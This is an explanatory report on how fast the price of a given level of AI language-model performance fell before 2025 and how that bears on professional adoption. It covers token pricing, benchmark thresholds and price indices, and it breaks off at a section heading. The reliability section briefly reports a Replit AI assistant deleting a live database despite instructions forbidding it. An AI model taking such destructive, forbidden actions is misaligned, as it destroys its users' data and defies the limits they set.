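# How fast frontier AI models became cheaper and more reliable before 2025, and how quickly professionals adopted them

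## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Large language models are AI systems that take in text and produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use them, as do tools that write software, search documents or answer customers. People often make two claims about these models together. The first is that frontier models, the most capable models available at a given date, became much cheaper and more reliable in the few years before 2025. The second is that professional use lags behind these gains, so most people in a job start using a model routinely only some time after it becomes good and cheap enough for their work.

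The second claim depends on a starting date, which has to come from the first. Suppose programmers were using AI heavily by mid-2025. The delay was one year if models first became worth using for routine programming in mid-2024, and three years if that happened in mid-2022. Measuring and explaining that delay therefore requires establishing what improved, when, and by which measure. Price is easier to establish because companies publish it, and every estimate shows that it has fallen by a large factor. Reliability is harder to measure. When OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it called the model more reliable than the one before but warned that it "still is not fully reliable".

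### How companies charge for a model

Most professional software reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send a request to another and get a reply. OpenAI (2020) described its first API as a "text in, text out" interface. A developer's program sends text over the internet, and the model runs on the company's machines and returns new text. A lawyer using a document search tool may depend on a model in this way without knowing which one. Researchers who study prices mostly follow API prices because companies meter and bill every request, whereas chatbot subscriptions usually charge a flat monthly fee and cap use.

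Providers bill for the use of their models by the token. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three-quarters of a word. A 3,000-word report is therefore roughly 4,000 tokens. The ratio varies with the language and with the scheme a model uses to split text. In OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), one short greeting takes 27 tokens in English and 145 in Gujarati under the older scheme, but 24 and 33 under the new one. At the same price per token, the Gujarati greeting would cost over three-quarters less under the new scheme.

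Companies charge one price for input tokens (the question, the instructions and any attached documents) and a higher price for output tokens (the text the model writes). OpenAI launched GPT-4 at $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, or $30 and $60 per million, the unit now usually used to quote prices. Microsoft charged the same on its cloud service.

Two prices per model make comparison awkward. In November 2023 OpenAI brought out GPT-4 Turbo with input at a third of GPT-4's price and output at half. Whether that made it 50% or 67% cheaper, or something in between, depends on how much a customer sends and how much comes back. Analysts settle the matter by assuming a fixed mix. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, follows the testing firm Artificial Analysis in counting three parts input to one part output. The result is the blended price:

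blended price = (3 × input price + 1 × output price) ÷ 4

GPT-4's blended price at launch was (3 × $30 + $60) ÷ 4 = $37.50 per million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, at $10 for input and $30 for output, cost $15, or 60% less.

The blended price is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to any one customer's bill because few jobs match the three-to-one mix exactly. Condensing a contract of 10,000 tokens into a summary of 500 would have cost 33 cents with GPT-4, or about $31 per million tokens. Drafting a report of 2,000 tokens from an instruction of 200 would have cost under 13 cents, or about $57 per million.

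### Benchmarks and reasoning models

A cheaper model may also be a worse one, so comparing prices over time requires holding quality constant. Researchers do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can run on many models. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. GPQA Diamond has PhD-level science questions, and HumanEval has programming problems. In Chatbot Arena, people compare the replies of two chatbots, and their votes, rather than an answer key, produce a rating like a chess player's.

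The price at fixed performance is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a chosen score on a benchmark. Epoch AI goes through models in order of release and keeps each one that reaches the score at a lower price than every earlier model that did.

Developers sometimes train a model on benchmark questions by accident, or tune it with the benchmark in mind, which raises its score without a matching gain elsewhere. Scores are also noisy. Epoch AI compared 33 GPQA Diamond evaluations that both it and Artificial Analysis had on record, and the two scores differed by 2.9 percentage points on average. An error of that size hardly matters next to a many-fold fall in price, but it can affect whether a cheap model counts as having reached a particular score, and so shift the date on which the price appears to drop.

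Reasoning models further complicate the cost calculation. Developers train these models, by rewarding successful attempts, to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, and explained that users would see only a summary of these steps. Customers still pay for the hidden text at the output rate. If a model produces 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 300-token answer, the customer is billed for 5,300 output tokens, nearly 18 times the number in the visible answer. On the day of o1's release, the software developer Willison (2024) wrote in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* of "major trade-offs in terms of cost and performance".

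Buyers care about the cost per task, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens a model uses to finish the task. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task if it uses more tokens. For this reason, Epoch AI leaves reasoning models out of its per-token price trends.

### What "changed sharply" can mean

People who say that AI changed sharply by the end of 2024 may mean that the total change was large, that progress broke from its earlier trend, or that AI crossed a capability threshold.

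Suppose the cost of a task falls by the same factor, r, every year. After T years, it has fallen by a factor of r^T. With r = 10, a task that costs $50 at the start costs $5 after one year, 50 cents after two and 5 cents after three, a thousandfold drop. The total drop is large, but it happens at a steady rate. On a chart where each step up the price axis is a tenfold increase, the path is a straight line, and someone who had seen the first year could have forecast the third.

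A break from the earlier trend is a change in r itself, and it can occur while the total change is still modest. If a price has been falling by 5% a year and then starts falling by 20% a year, the trend has clearly changed, but two years later a customer still pays 64% of what the task cost when the faster decline began. Epoch AI reports faster price declines after January 2024 but cautions that the fastest ones are recent and may not last.

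A capability threshold is the point at which a model is good and cheap enough to be worth using for a given job. Suppose a model does the earlier $50 task acceptably well, and the finished work is worth 50 cents to a certain buyer. The cost falls to that value after log(50 ÷ 0.5) ÷ log(10) = 2 years. Although the cost falls at the same rate throughout, the change is abrupt for the buyer, because buying made no sense the month before and makes sense the month after. A buyer to whom the same work is worth $5 reaches the threshold a year earlier.

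Prices can also fall a long way without crossing a threshold. A hospital pharmacy that cannot tolerate a wrong dose will refuse an unreliable answer even if it is free. In another job, a gain in quality too small to change a trend line may be enough to cross the threshold.

People arguing about 2024 can easily confuse these meanings. A thousandfold fall in price is not evidence of a break, and neither is a rush of new users, since steady progress could have brought many similar jobs over their thresholds at about the same time. The threshold matters most for measuring the delay between capability and use, because the delay begins when a job crosses it, and that date differs from job to job.

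### Accuracy and reliability, availability and adoption

Accuracy is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model gets right on a single try. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the model succeeds when the same task is repeated or slightly changed.

Suppose two tools enter invoices into a firm's accounts, each with an accuracy of 90%. One gets every foreign-currency invoice wrong and all the others right, so the office can send foreign invoices to a clerk and leave the rest to the tool. The other gets a random tenth wrong, and a different tenth if someone runs the batch again, so the clerk has to check every invoice and most of the saving may disappear. Both tools would get the same score on a benchmark. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to average success rates and proposes separate measures of reliability.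 It adds that an average also treats a harmless formatting slip and a destructive act as equal failures. One of its real cases is an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Inconsistency was obvious to ordinary users from the start. In its list of ChatGPT's limitations, OpenAI (2022) said the model might claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded.

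Availability also differs from adoption, which is how much people use a tool once they have it. Suppose a company buys licences for a coding assistant for all 200 of its programmers. The tool is then available to all of them, but perhaps 120 try it at least once, 30 use it in a typical week, and it writes 5% of the firm's new code. The adoption rate is 60%, 15% or 5%, depending on what one counts, so an adoption figure is of little use unless we know what it measures. Adoption lag is the time from when AI models cross a capability threshold until adoption reaches a stated level.

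Part of that lag can be a wait for access. OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 to developers who requested a place, and it dropped the waiting list in November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). By March 2021, more than 300 applications used its GPT-3 model, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). That number suggests real interest among developers but doesn't show how many people used the applications at work. GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022, but most people first used it through ChatGPT at the end of November. GPT-4 also had a waiting list. OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained" and opened the model to all developers about four months after the launch. Slow uptake during these waits may have little to do with reluctance among professionals.

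### The models up to December 2024

Eight models matter most for the period. OpenAI made six of them, five general-purpose models and its first reasoning model, o1. The other two come from Anthropic, an American rival, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download.

| Model | Developer | Release | Access at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | June 2020 | API, on request; no waiting list from 18 November 2021 |
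| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 30 November 2022 | Free to the public through ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | ChatGPT subscribers; API by waiting list until July 2023 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 6 November 2023 | Preview for all paying developers |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | API and ChatGPT, including its free tier |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | API and Anthropic's chatbot, including its free tier |
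| o1 | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 (preview) | ChatGPT and selected API developers |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 26 December 2024 | API and free download |

Price records do not always begin when a model is released. Epoch AI's price series for GPT-3 begins in November 2021, seventeen months after the API opened.

As of December 2026, the strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are far more capable than all eight and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

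## How far the price of a fixed level of performance fell

In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens. By February 2025, a model that scored slightly higher on the MMLU benchmark cost 18 cents per million. Most estimates of how fast AI became cheaper come from comparisons like this. They all show a very large fall in price, but the yearly rate depends heavily on the score and dates a researcher picks.

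### The threshold method

The researcher chooses a benchmark score, usually that of a well-known model at its release, and lists each new low in the price at fixed performance. The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of those prices:

log₁₀(price) = a − b × t

t is the time in years since the first model reached the score, a sets the line's starting height, and b is its slope. The price falls by a factor of 10^b each year, so a slope of 1 means a tenfold fall. Taking logarithms makes equal ratios count equally, so a fall from $10 to $1 weighs as much as a fall from $1 to 10 cents. In plain dollars, the first few expensive models would determine the slope, and all prices below a dollar would look like zero.

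*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski 2025), published by Epoch AI, tracks the price of fixed levels of performance on six benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval, Chatbot Arena and two sets of mathematics problems. On MMLU, five models successively set the lowest price for a score of at least 86%, the level GPT-4 reached. GPT-4 cost $37.50 in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo cost $15 that November. GPT-4o halved the price on 13 May 2024, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered it to $2.19 ten days later. No cheaper model in the data reached 86% until 5 February 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88% at $0.18.

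The price fell 208-fold from first to last over 1.9 years, or about 17-fold a year. A line fitted to all five prices has a = 1.82 and b = 1.20, which means the price fell 16-fold a year, or halved every three months.

The fitted line is far from some of the individual prices. It starts at $66, when GPT-4 cost $37.50, and ends at 35 cents, about twice the price of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Prices fell in a few large steps with months of no change between them, so a fitted rate describes two or three years reasonably well but any single quarter poorly.

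### How the benchmark and the end date change the answer

Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. In its headline example, the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi-4 beat GPT-4's score for $0.12 per million tokens, less than 1/300 of what GPT-4 had cost. But the 40-fold rate is for a rather weak performance, since GPT-4 got only 33% of the questions right and guessing among the four possible answers would get 25%.

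The price of matching GPT-4's performance fell at quite different rates on other benchmarks. The yearly rates below come from Epoch AI's fitted lines, and every series starts at $37.50.

| Benchmark | GPT-4's score | Last record price | Total fall | Fitted fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86% | $0.18 (February 2025) | over 200-fold | 16-fold |
| HumanEval | 67% | $0.10 (July 2024) | over 350-fold | 37-fold |
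| GPQA Diamond | 33% | $0.12 (December 2024) | over 300-fold | 40-fold |
| MATH, hardest problems | 23% | $0.12 (December 2024) | over 300-fold | 73-fold |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,186 points | $0.07 (October 2024) | over 500-fold | 75-fold |

GPT-4-level performance became cheap sooner for some tasks than for others, in large part because GPT-4's lead varied from test to test. It was barely ahead on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, and three months later a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much cheaper OpenAI model, beat its score at $3.25. On MMLU, which covers a broad range of academic subjects, no model from outside OpenAI matched GPT-4 at a lower price for fourteen months.

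The choice of end date matters as much. The price in the MMLU series was still $2.19 at the end of December 2024, a fall of about 5-fold a year since March 2023. Extending the period by five weeks raises the rate to 17-fold a year. Part of this jump may come from the lack of an MMLU score for DeepSeek-V3, which cost $0.48 from late December and was well ahead of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond and in Chatbot Arena.

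On GPQA Diamond, the annual rate of price decline is lower when measured through December 2024 than through May. The price had fallen to 13 cents by May, a rate of about 130-fold a year, but it fell only one more cent by December. Calculated from the first and last prices, the rate through December is 27-fold a year. The fitted line gives 40-fold because it starts above the actual first price, at $53, and ends below the actual last price, at 8 cents.

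The 900-fold figure comes from a short series. The price of matching GPT-4o's GPQA Diamond score of 53% fell 63-fold in seven months, from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December, and the fitted rate extrapolates that fall to a full year. The result also depends on Phi-4, the last model in the series, which scored exactly 53%. Had it scored 52%, the cheapest qualifying model at the end of the year would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48, and the fall would have been 16-fold. Two testers of the same model routinely get scores more than a point apart on this benchmark. The price fell most slowly, 9-fold a year, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on MMLU and HumanEval, which cost only a few dollars to begin with.

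Some of the dates are also too early. Epoch AI lists Google's small model Gemini 1.5 Flash at $0.13 from its release in May 2024. But Google cut the price by about 75% later that summer, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The new prices were $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output. Requests under 128,000 tokens were half that, which gives a blended price of $0.13. Buyers in May therefore paid roughly four times the listed price. The $2.19 listed for Gemini 1.5 Pro may also be dated too early, since it is the same for the May and September versions. Errors of a few months hardly affect a rate measured over two years, but they matter a good deal for identifying the month in 2024 when prices dropped.

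The fall in price also extends beyond these six benchmarks. By mid-2025, a model could almost match the best score of April 2024 on a test of teaching knowledge, described in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), at less than 1/400 of the cost.

### Estimates from 2024 and 2026

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) had earlier estimated that the price fell tenfold a year. It was published in November 2024 by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Appenzeller tracked the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU. In November 2021, only GPT-3 reached that score, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small version of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, reached it at 6 cents per million tokens, a thousandfold fall. The price of a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4, fell 62-fold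 in about twenty months.

Appenzeller's method was rougher than Epoch AI's. He considered only OpenAI, Anthropic and Llama models, took a plain average of input and output prices, and warned that developers might have trained models on MMLU questions. Even so, Epoch AI's price series for GPT-3's MMLU score falls at nearly the same pace, about 12-fold a year, so his tenfold figure was a fair summary of that one benchmark up to late 2024. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) priced whole benchmark runs and estimated a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

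Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026 with *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which covered five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It found that the cost of a given score had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. At that rate, about 8% of the cost remains after a year (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall. The study measured cost per question, which let it include reasoning models despite their long hidden workings. The rate of decline varied far less between benchmarks than in the 2025 study, from 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. A summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), extends the 13-fold rate back to November 2021, but on coarser evidence.

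For adoption, the most useful finding is that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time. Roodman and Bye report that it falls by 66% per quarter, or 75-fold a year, when a model first reaches that level, and by 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability only until competitors catch up.

If the decline slows evenly between those two rates, the cost falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second, or about 350-fold in total. A task that cost $50 when a model first managed it would cost about $1.35 after one year and 14 cents after two. Most of the dollar saving comes in the first year, so for many jobs, only months should pass between a model being good enough and being cheap enough.

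In the 2026 study, Roodman and Bye give an example of a 725-fold price fall, but its starting model and release date don't match. They write that OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released on 31 January 2025, could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 just under eighteen months later. The economist Tabarrok (2026) repeated the example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. The model OpenAI released on 31 January was o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative, as Du (2026) records in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, which places o3 itself in the second quarter of 2025.

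The date therefore suggests o3-mini, but the cost fits o3 better. o3-mini cost $4.40 per million output tokens, so 30 cents would have bought about 68,000 tokens for each multiple-choice question, an implausibly long answer. o3's input price was nine times that of o3-mini. If its output price was also nine times as high, 30 cents would have bought about 7,500 tokens, a more ordinary amount of reasoning. A 725-fold fall over eighteen months is about 80-fold a year. If the starting model was o3, the fall took sixteen months at most, a rate of at least 140-fold a year.

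The comparison is just as sensitive to the end price. On 30 July 2026, Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut Luna's input price from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens. That date is almost exactly eighteen months after 31 January 2025, so the example seems to use the new price. At the old price, the fall would have been about 145-fold, assuming OpenAI cut the output price in proportion. The 13-fold average is much more reliable than this example because it draws on many scores and dates.

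### What the best models cost

A customer who always wanted the best model available saw nothing like a 13-fold fall each year. These are list prices per million tokens for leading models of the period:

| Model | Date of price | Input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 | $30 | $15.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | $15 | $75 | $30.00 |
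| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | $7.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $3 | $15 | $6.00 |
| GPT-4o, new version | August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 | $4.38 |
| o1, preview | September 2024 | $15 | $60 | $26.25 |

The blended price fell by a factor of 8.6 in the seventeen months from GPT-4 to the August version of GPT-4o. The fall was uneven, since Anthropic charged twice as much for Claude 3 Opus as OpenAI was charging for GPT-4 Turbo. Then o1 cost six times as much per token as GPT-4o, and Appenzeller pointed out that its output price of $60 was the same as GPT-3's at launch. OpenAI's price per token for its most capable model fell by only 30% in the eighteen months from GPT-4 to o1.

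In February 2025, OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, a blended price two and a half times that of the original GPT-4. By then, DeepSeek was selling its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du takes this gap as evidence that o1's price reflected OpenAI's market power more than the company's costs.

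Du also finds almost no trend in flagship prices between 2024 and early 2026. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Du defines a flagship as a model that costs over $5 per million input tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a top model that launched at $3, is therefore excluded, and the group's average cannot fall very far. But the list prices above also suggest that flagship prices did not fall steadily, and they don't depend on Du's definition. Companies price a new leading model by what customers will pay for something they cannot get elsewhere, and that amount did not fall steadily.

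Professional users can therefore truthfully give opposite accounts of how their costs changed over the same two years. A company that chose a model in 2023, found it good enough for sorting customer emails and later switched to the cheapest equivalent would have seen that part of its bill fall to almost nothing. A law firm that moved to the strongest model at each release would have got a better model each time, paying several times less per token by the summer of 2024, then much more again if it adopted o1.

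### Whether prices broke from their trend in 2024

Du reports a break in token prices on 1 May 2024, based on a Chow test of 60 list prices from 2020 to 2026. The test checks whether separate trend lines before and after a chosen date fit the prices so much better than a single line that chance is an unlikely explanation. The test statistic was 5.74, and the probability of a value that high would be 0.005 if there had been no break.

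That probability is correct only if the researcher chose the date in advance. Du tried every candidate date and kept the strongest, which makes a high value more likely to occur by chance. Such a search requires a stricter cut-off, which for this kind of test is about 5.9 at the usual 5% level. The result falls just short of it.

A more basic problem is that the 60 prices in the test, 16 from before the break and 44 from after it, belong to models of very different quality. Companies released many small, cheap models in 2024, including GPT-4o mini at $0.15 per million input tokens. These releases lower the average price on the market even if the price of each level of performance falls no faster than before. The test may well have picked up a change in the range of products on sale.

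Tracking the price of a fixed level of performance avoids this problem, and in Epoch AI's data one such price decline slowed while another sped up. The price of matching GPT-3's MMLU score fell about 17-fold a year from November 2021 to December 2023, then only 3.5-fold a year up to October 2024. The price of matching GPT-4's GPQA Diamond score fell just 2.5-fold in the first eight months, from $37.50 to $15, and then 125-fold in the next thirteen. A market-wide acceleration in 2024 should have sped up both declines.

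Epoch AI found its fastest price falls after January 2024. But several of the series showing those falls began only in 2024, so they cover the early months, when prices fall fastest according to later evidence from Roodman and Bye. A fairer test compares different levels of performance at the same age. The table below, calculated from Epoch AI's data, shows how far the price of each level fell in its first year. For GPT-3's level, the first year starts when the price data begin.

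| Benchmark | Model that set the level | First year | Price at start and end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-3 | from November 2021 | $60 to $20 | 3-fold |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5 | from November 2022 | $20 to $0.75 | 27-fold |
| MMLU | GPT-4 | from March 2023 | $37.50 to $15 | 2.5-fold |
| MMLU | GPT-4 Turbo | from November 2023 | $15 to $3.50 | 4-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4 | from March 2023 | $37.50 to $0.50 | 75-fold |
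| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4 Turbo | from November 2023 | $15 to $2.19 | 7-fold |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 | from March 2023 | $37.50 to $6 | 6-fold |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 Turbo | from November 2023 | $15 to $0.13 | 115-fold |

Newer performance levels became cheaper much faster than older ones on Chatbot Arena and more slowly on GPQA Diamond, while on MMLU there is no sign that they became cheaper faster. These results are fragile. Phi-4 matched GPT-4 Turbo's GPQA Diamond score for $0.12 five weeks after GPT-4 Turbo's first year ended, and counting it would turn the 7-fold price fall into a 125-fold one. Each series has too few models to establish a general change of pace in 2024 or to rule out a moderate one.

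The price fell suddenly for buyers who wanted GPT-4-level performance. Until February 2024, OpenAI had made every model in the price series for matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond and Chatbot Arena. Then Mistral, Anthropic, Meta and Google all released cheaper models at that level within about three months. On Chatbot Arena, the price of matching GPT-4 fell from $15 at the beginning of March to $0.89 by 18 April, when Meta released Llama 3. This 17-fold fall took under seven weeks and does not depend on the doubtful date for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

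Spring 2024 is therefore a reasonable date for when price stopped being much of an obstacle for work that needed a chatbot about as good as the original GPT-4. Simpler work had reached that point earlier. A model that matched GPT-3.5's MMLU score cost only 75 cents per million tokens in November 2023, and one that matched GPT-3's cost 20 cents a month later. In September 2024, o1 still cost $26.25 per million tokens, and the cost of each answer also depended on how many tokens it took.

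## Why price estimates disagree and what a finished task costs

AI prices fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, according to an index that André, Bétin and colleagues built for the OECD. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares that index with other estimates. An 80% fall over twenty-two months is a fivefold drop, or about 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that, over partly the same months, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

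List prices are public, so faulty price data cannot explain much of such a wide gap. The estimates differ because researchers compare different things. Some track every model on sale, while others track only the cheapest one that is good enough. Most measure the price per token, but a few measure the cost of a finished task.

### Matched-model and hedonic indices

To measure inflation, statisticians have to separate changes in price from changes in the product. The simplest tool is a matched-model index, which averages the price changes of the individual models on sale in both the current month and the previous one. A new model enters the average only in its second month, because it has no earlier price to compare in its first.

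To build a hedonic index, a statistician uses a regression to estimate what buyers pay for quality, then calculates how prices would have changed if quality had stayed the same. A toy market with three models shows how much the two methods' results can differ.

| Model | Benchmark score | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $2 | $2 |
| B | 60 | $8 | $8 |
| C | 70 | not yet on sale | $4 |

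The prices of A and B stay the same, so the matched-model index does not fall. But a customer who needs a score of 60 can now pay $4 instead of $8.

The hedonic index comes from fitting this equation to the five prices:

log(price) = α + β × score + δ × (1 in year 2, 0 in year 1)

Here β is the extra price that goes with an extra point, and δ is the change in price between the two years for a model with the same score. In the best fit, ten more points go with a 52% higher price, so 6.7 more points go with a 32% higher price. The average score rises by 6.7 points, from 50 to 56.7, but the average price (geometric mean) is $4 in both years. The price of a model with a given score therefore fell to 1 ÷ 1.32 of its old level, a drop of 24%.

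The threshold method, applied to a score of 60, gives a drop of 50%. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A customer who can switch from B to C halves their bill, while one who stays with B saves nothing. The 24% figure covers all the models on sale, including the cheap, weak model A, which nobody has undercut.

### What the indices show

The OECD index adjusts for quality using each model's characteristics. It covers more than text models and weights its parts by assumed demand. An average this broad should fall more slowly than the price of reaching a single well-chosen benchmark score, because it includes many models that few careful buyers would still choose.

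Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived web pages, and used 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate a single capability number for each of 782 models. The main results cover January 2025 to July 2026, after GPT-4-level performance had become cheap, so they cannot establish how fast prices fell before 2025.

Over those eighteen months the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in natural logarithms, or 7%. The hedonic index fell by 0.51, or 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. As in the toy market, price cuts contributed almost nothing to this decline. It came from new models that offered more for similar money, while the average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and two small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The hedonic index did not fall from January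 to July 2026.

The same pattern appeared earlier with microprocessors. Zhu cites Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2018), who found that the official US price index for microprocessors understated the fall in prices once chip makers stopped cutting the prices of older chips. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses matched models, without a hedonic adjustment, to price software in its consumer price index. Official statistics could therefore miss most of a fall in AI prices.

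The 40% figure is fragile. Zhu's tests flagged six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, in a pattern consistent with developers having trained on the questions. Dropping those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the spacing between them. In two of Zhu's three versions of the calculation, it also roughly halved the estimated price of extra capability. Across all the versions, the fall ranges from 29% to 59% a year.

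Even a 59% annual price decline is only 2.4-fold, far below the slowest of Epoch AI's rates. In Zhu's data, the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell by just 37% a year. The later period may explain part of the difference, and so may Zhu's decision to give obscure and popular models equal weight. For 56 models with usage records from one marketplace in 2025, the hedonic price fell about 7-fold a year unweighted and about 22-fold when Zhu weighted the models by the tokens customers bought. Those figures come from a small sample and a different form of the index, but they suggest that an unweighted index understates how fast prices fell for the models people used.

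Zhu also tried to measure the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether it fell. All twelve intervals for the change in that price and for its gap from the matched-model rate include zero. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens each model used per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply that count to every earlier month.

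### The cost of running a whole benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues had better token counts. They calculated the cost of a complete benchmark run by multiplying the number of tokens each model used, as recorded by Epoch AI, by the cheapest provider's price per token at the time, taken from archived Artificial Analysis pages. In the paper's March 2026 revision, the data cover April 2024 to November 2025 and three benchmarks: a set of competition mathematics problems in the style of the American AIME exam, GPQA Diamond, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software.

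For each benchmark they fitted this regression:

log(cost of a run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Time t is in years, and logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near the top, where each further point is harder to gain. Raising a score from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its logit, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds 1.21. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the cost of a run fell for models with the same score.

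Their main results exclude any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and cost, since a buyer who cares about those two things would not choose it. The median remaining model could complete all of GPQA Diamond for about 8 cents.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
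| AIME-style problems | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as 5- to 10-fold a year. The estimate for software, the field where adoption is best documented, is the weakest because it rests on 13 observations and its interval includes a rise in costs.

These rates are lower than most of Epoch AI's, but the difference has little to do with error. They measure the cost of a run, which falls more slowly than the price of a token because recent models use more tokens. The period also leaves out 2023 and the first months of 2024, and the regressions use many more models. As in the threshold estimates, better performance became cheaper faster. The cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

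In one band, models scoring between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, the cost dropped suddenly instead of following a steady trend. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, showed no such drop. Gundlach and colleagues suspect competition was the cause, because a purely technical advance should have made both open and closed models cheaper. In an earlier online post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found a similar irregularity around May 2024 when they grouped prices by score on a harder version of MMLU. They suggested that cheap open models had forced down the prices of the closed models that followed.

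The May date is doubtful because the post assigned prices collected in 2025 to each model's release date, so later cuts, such as the one on Gemini 1.5 Flash, appear earlier than they happened. The explanation is better supported, since several rivals undercut OpenAI that spring, including Meta with the open-weight Llama 3.

### Algorithms, hardware and competition

Since anyone can run an open-weight model, hosting companies can undercut each other until the price is close to the running cost. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the fall in open-weight prices as mostly technical. They assume that better hardware cuts the cost of a given amount of computing by 30% a year, divide the price fall by that improvement, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. The gap between closed and open models gives a rough measure of competition. The table applies the same method to their estimates,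 but uses all the best value models instead of only closed ones. The factors multiply to give the total.

| Source of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME-style problems |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

"Algorithms" here means everything technical except the chips. The cost of producing a token depends mainly on how many of a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, take part in the calculation. Developers reduce that number by training a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) or by designing a model to use only some of its parameters for each token ("mixture of experts"). Other methods use the same parameters more efficiently. In speculative sampling, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at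 once.

The threefold estimate for algorithms is similar on the two benchmarks, but it depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues counted every open-weight model rather than only the best-value ones, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2-fold a year, with an interval that includes no change. They note that developers also build models for speed or for skills the benchmark does not cover. The estimate for competition is even less certain, because it more than doubles from one benchmark to the other.

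How far prices can keep falling depends partly on how much of the past decline came from competition and how much from lower costs. Competition can bring a price down to cost only once, but better algorithms and chips can keep lowering the cost itself.

### Why the newest models cost more to run

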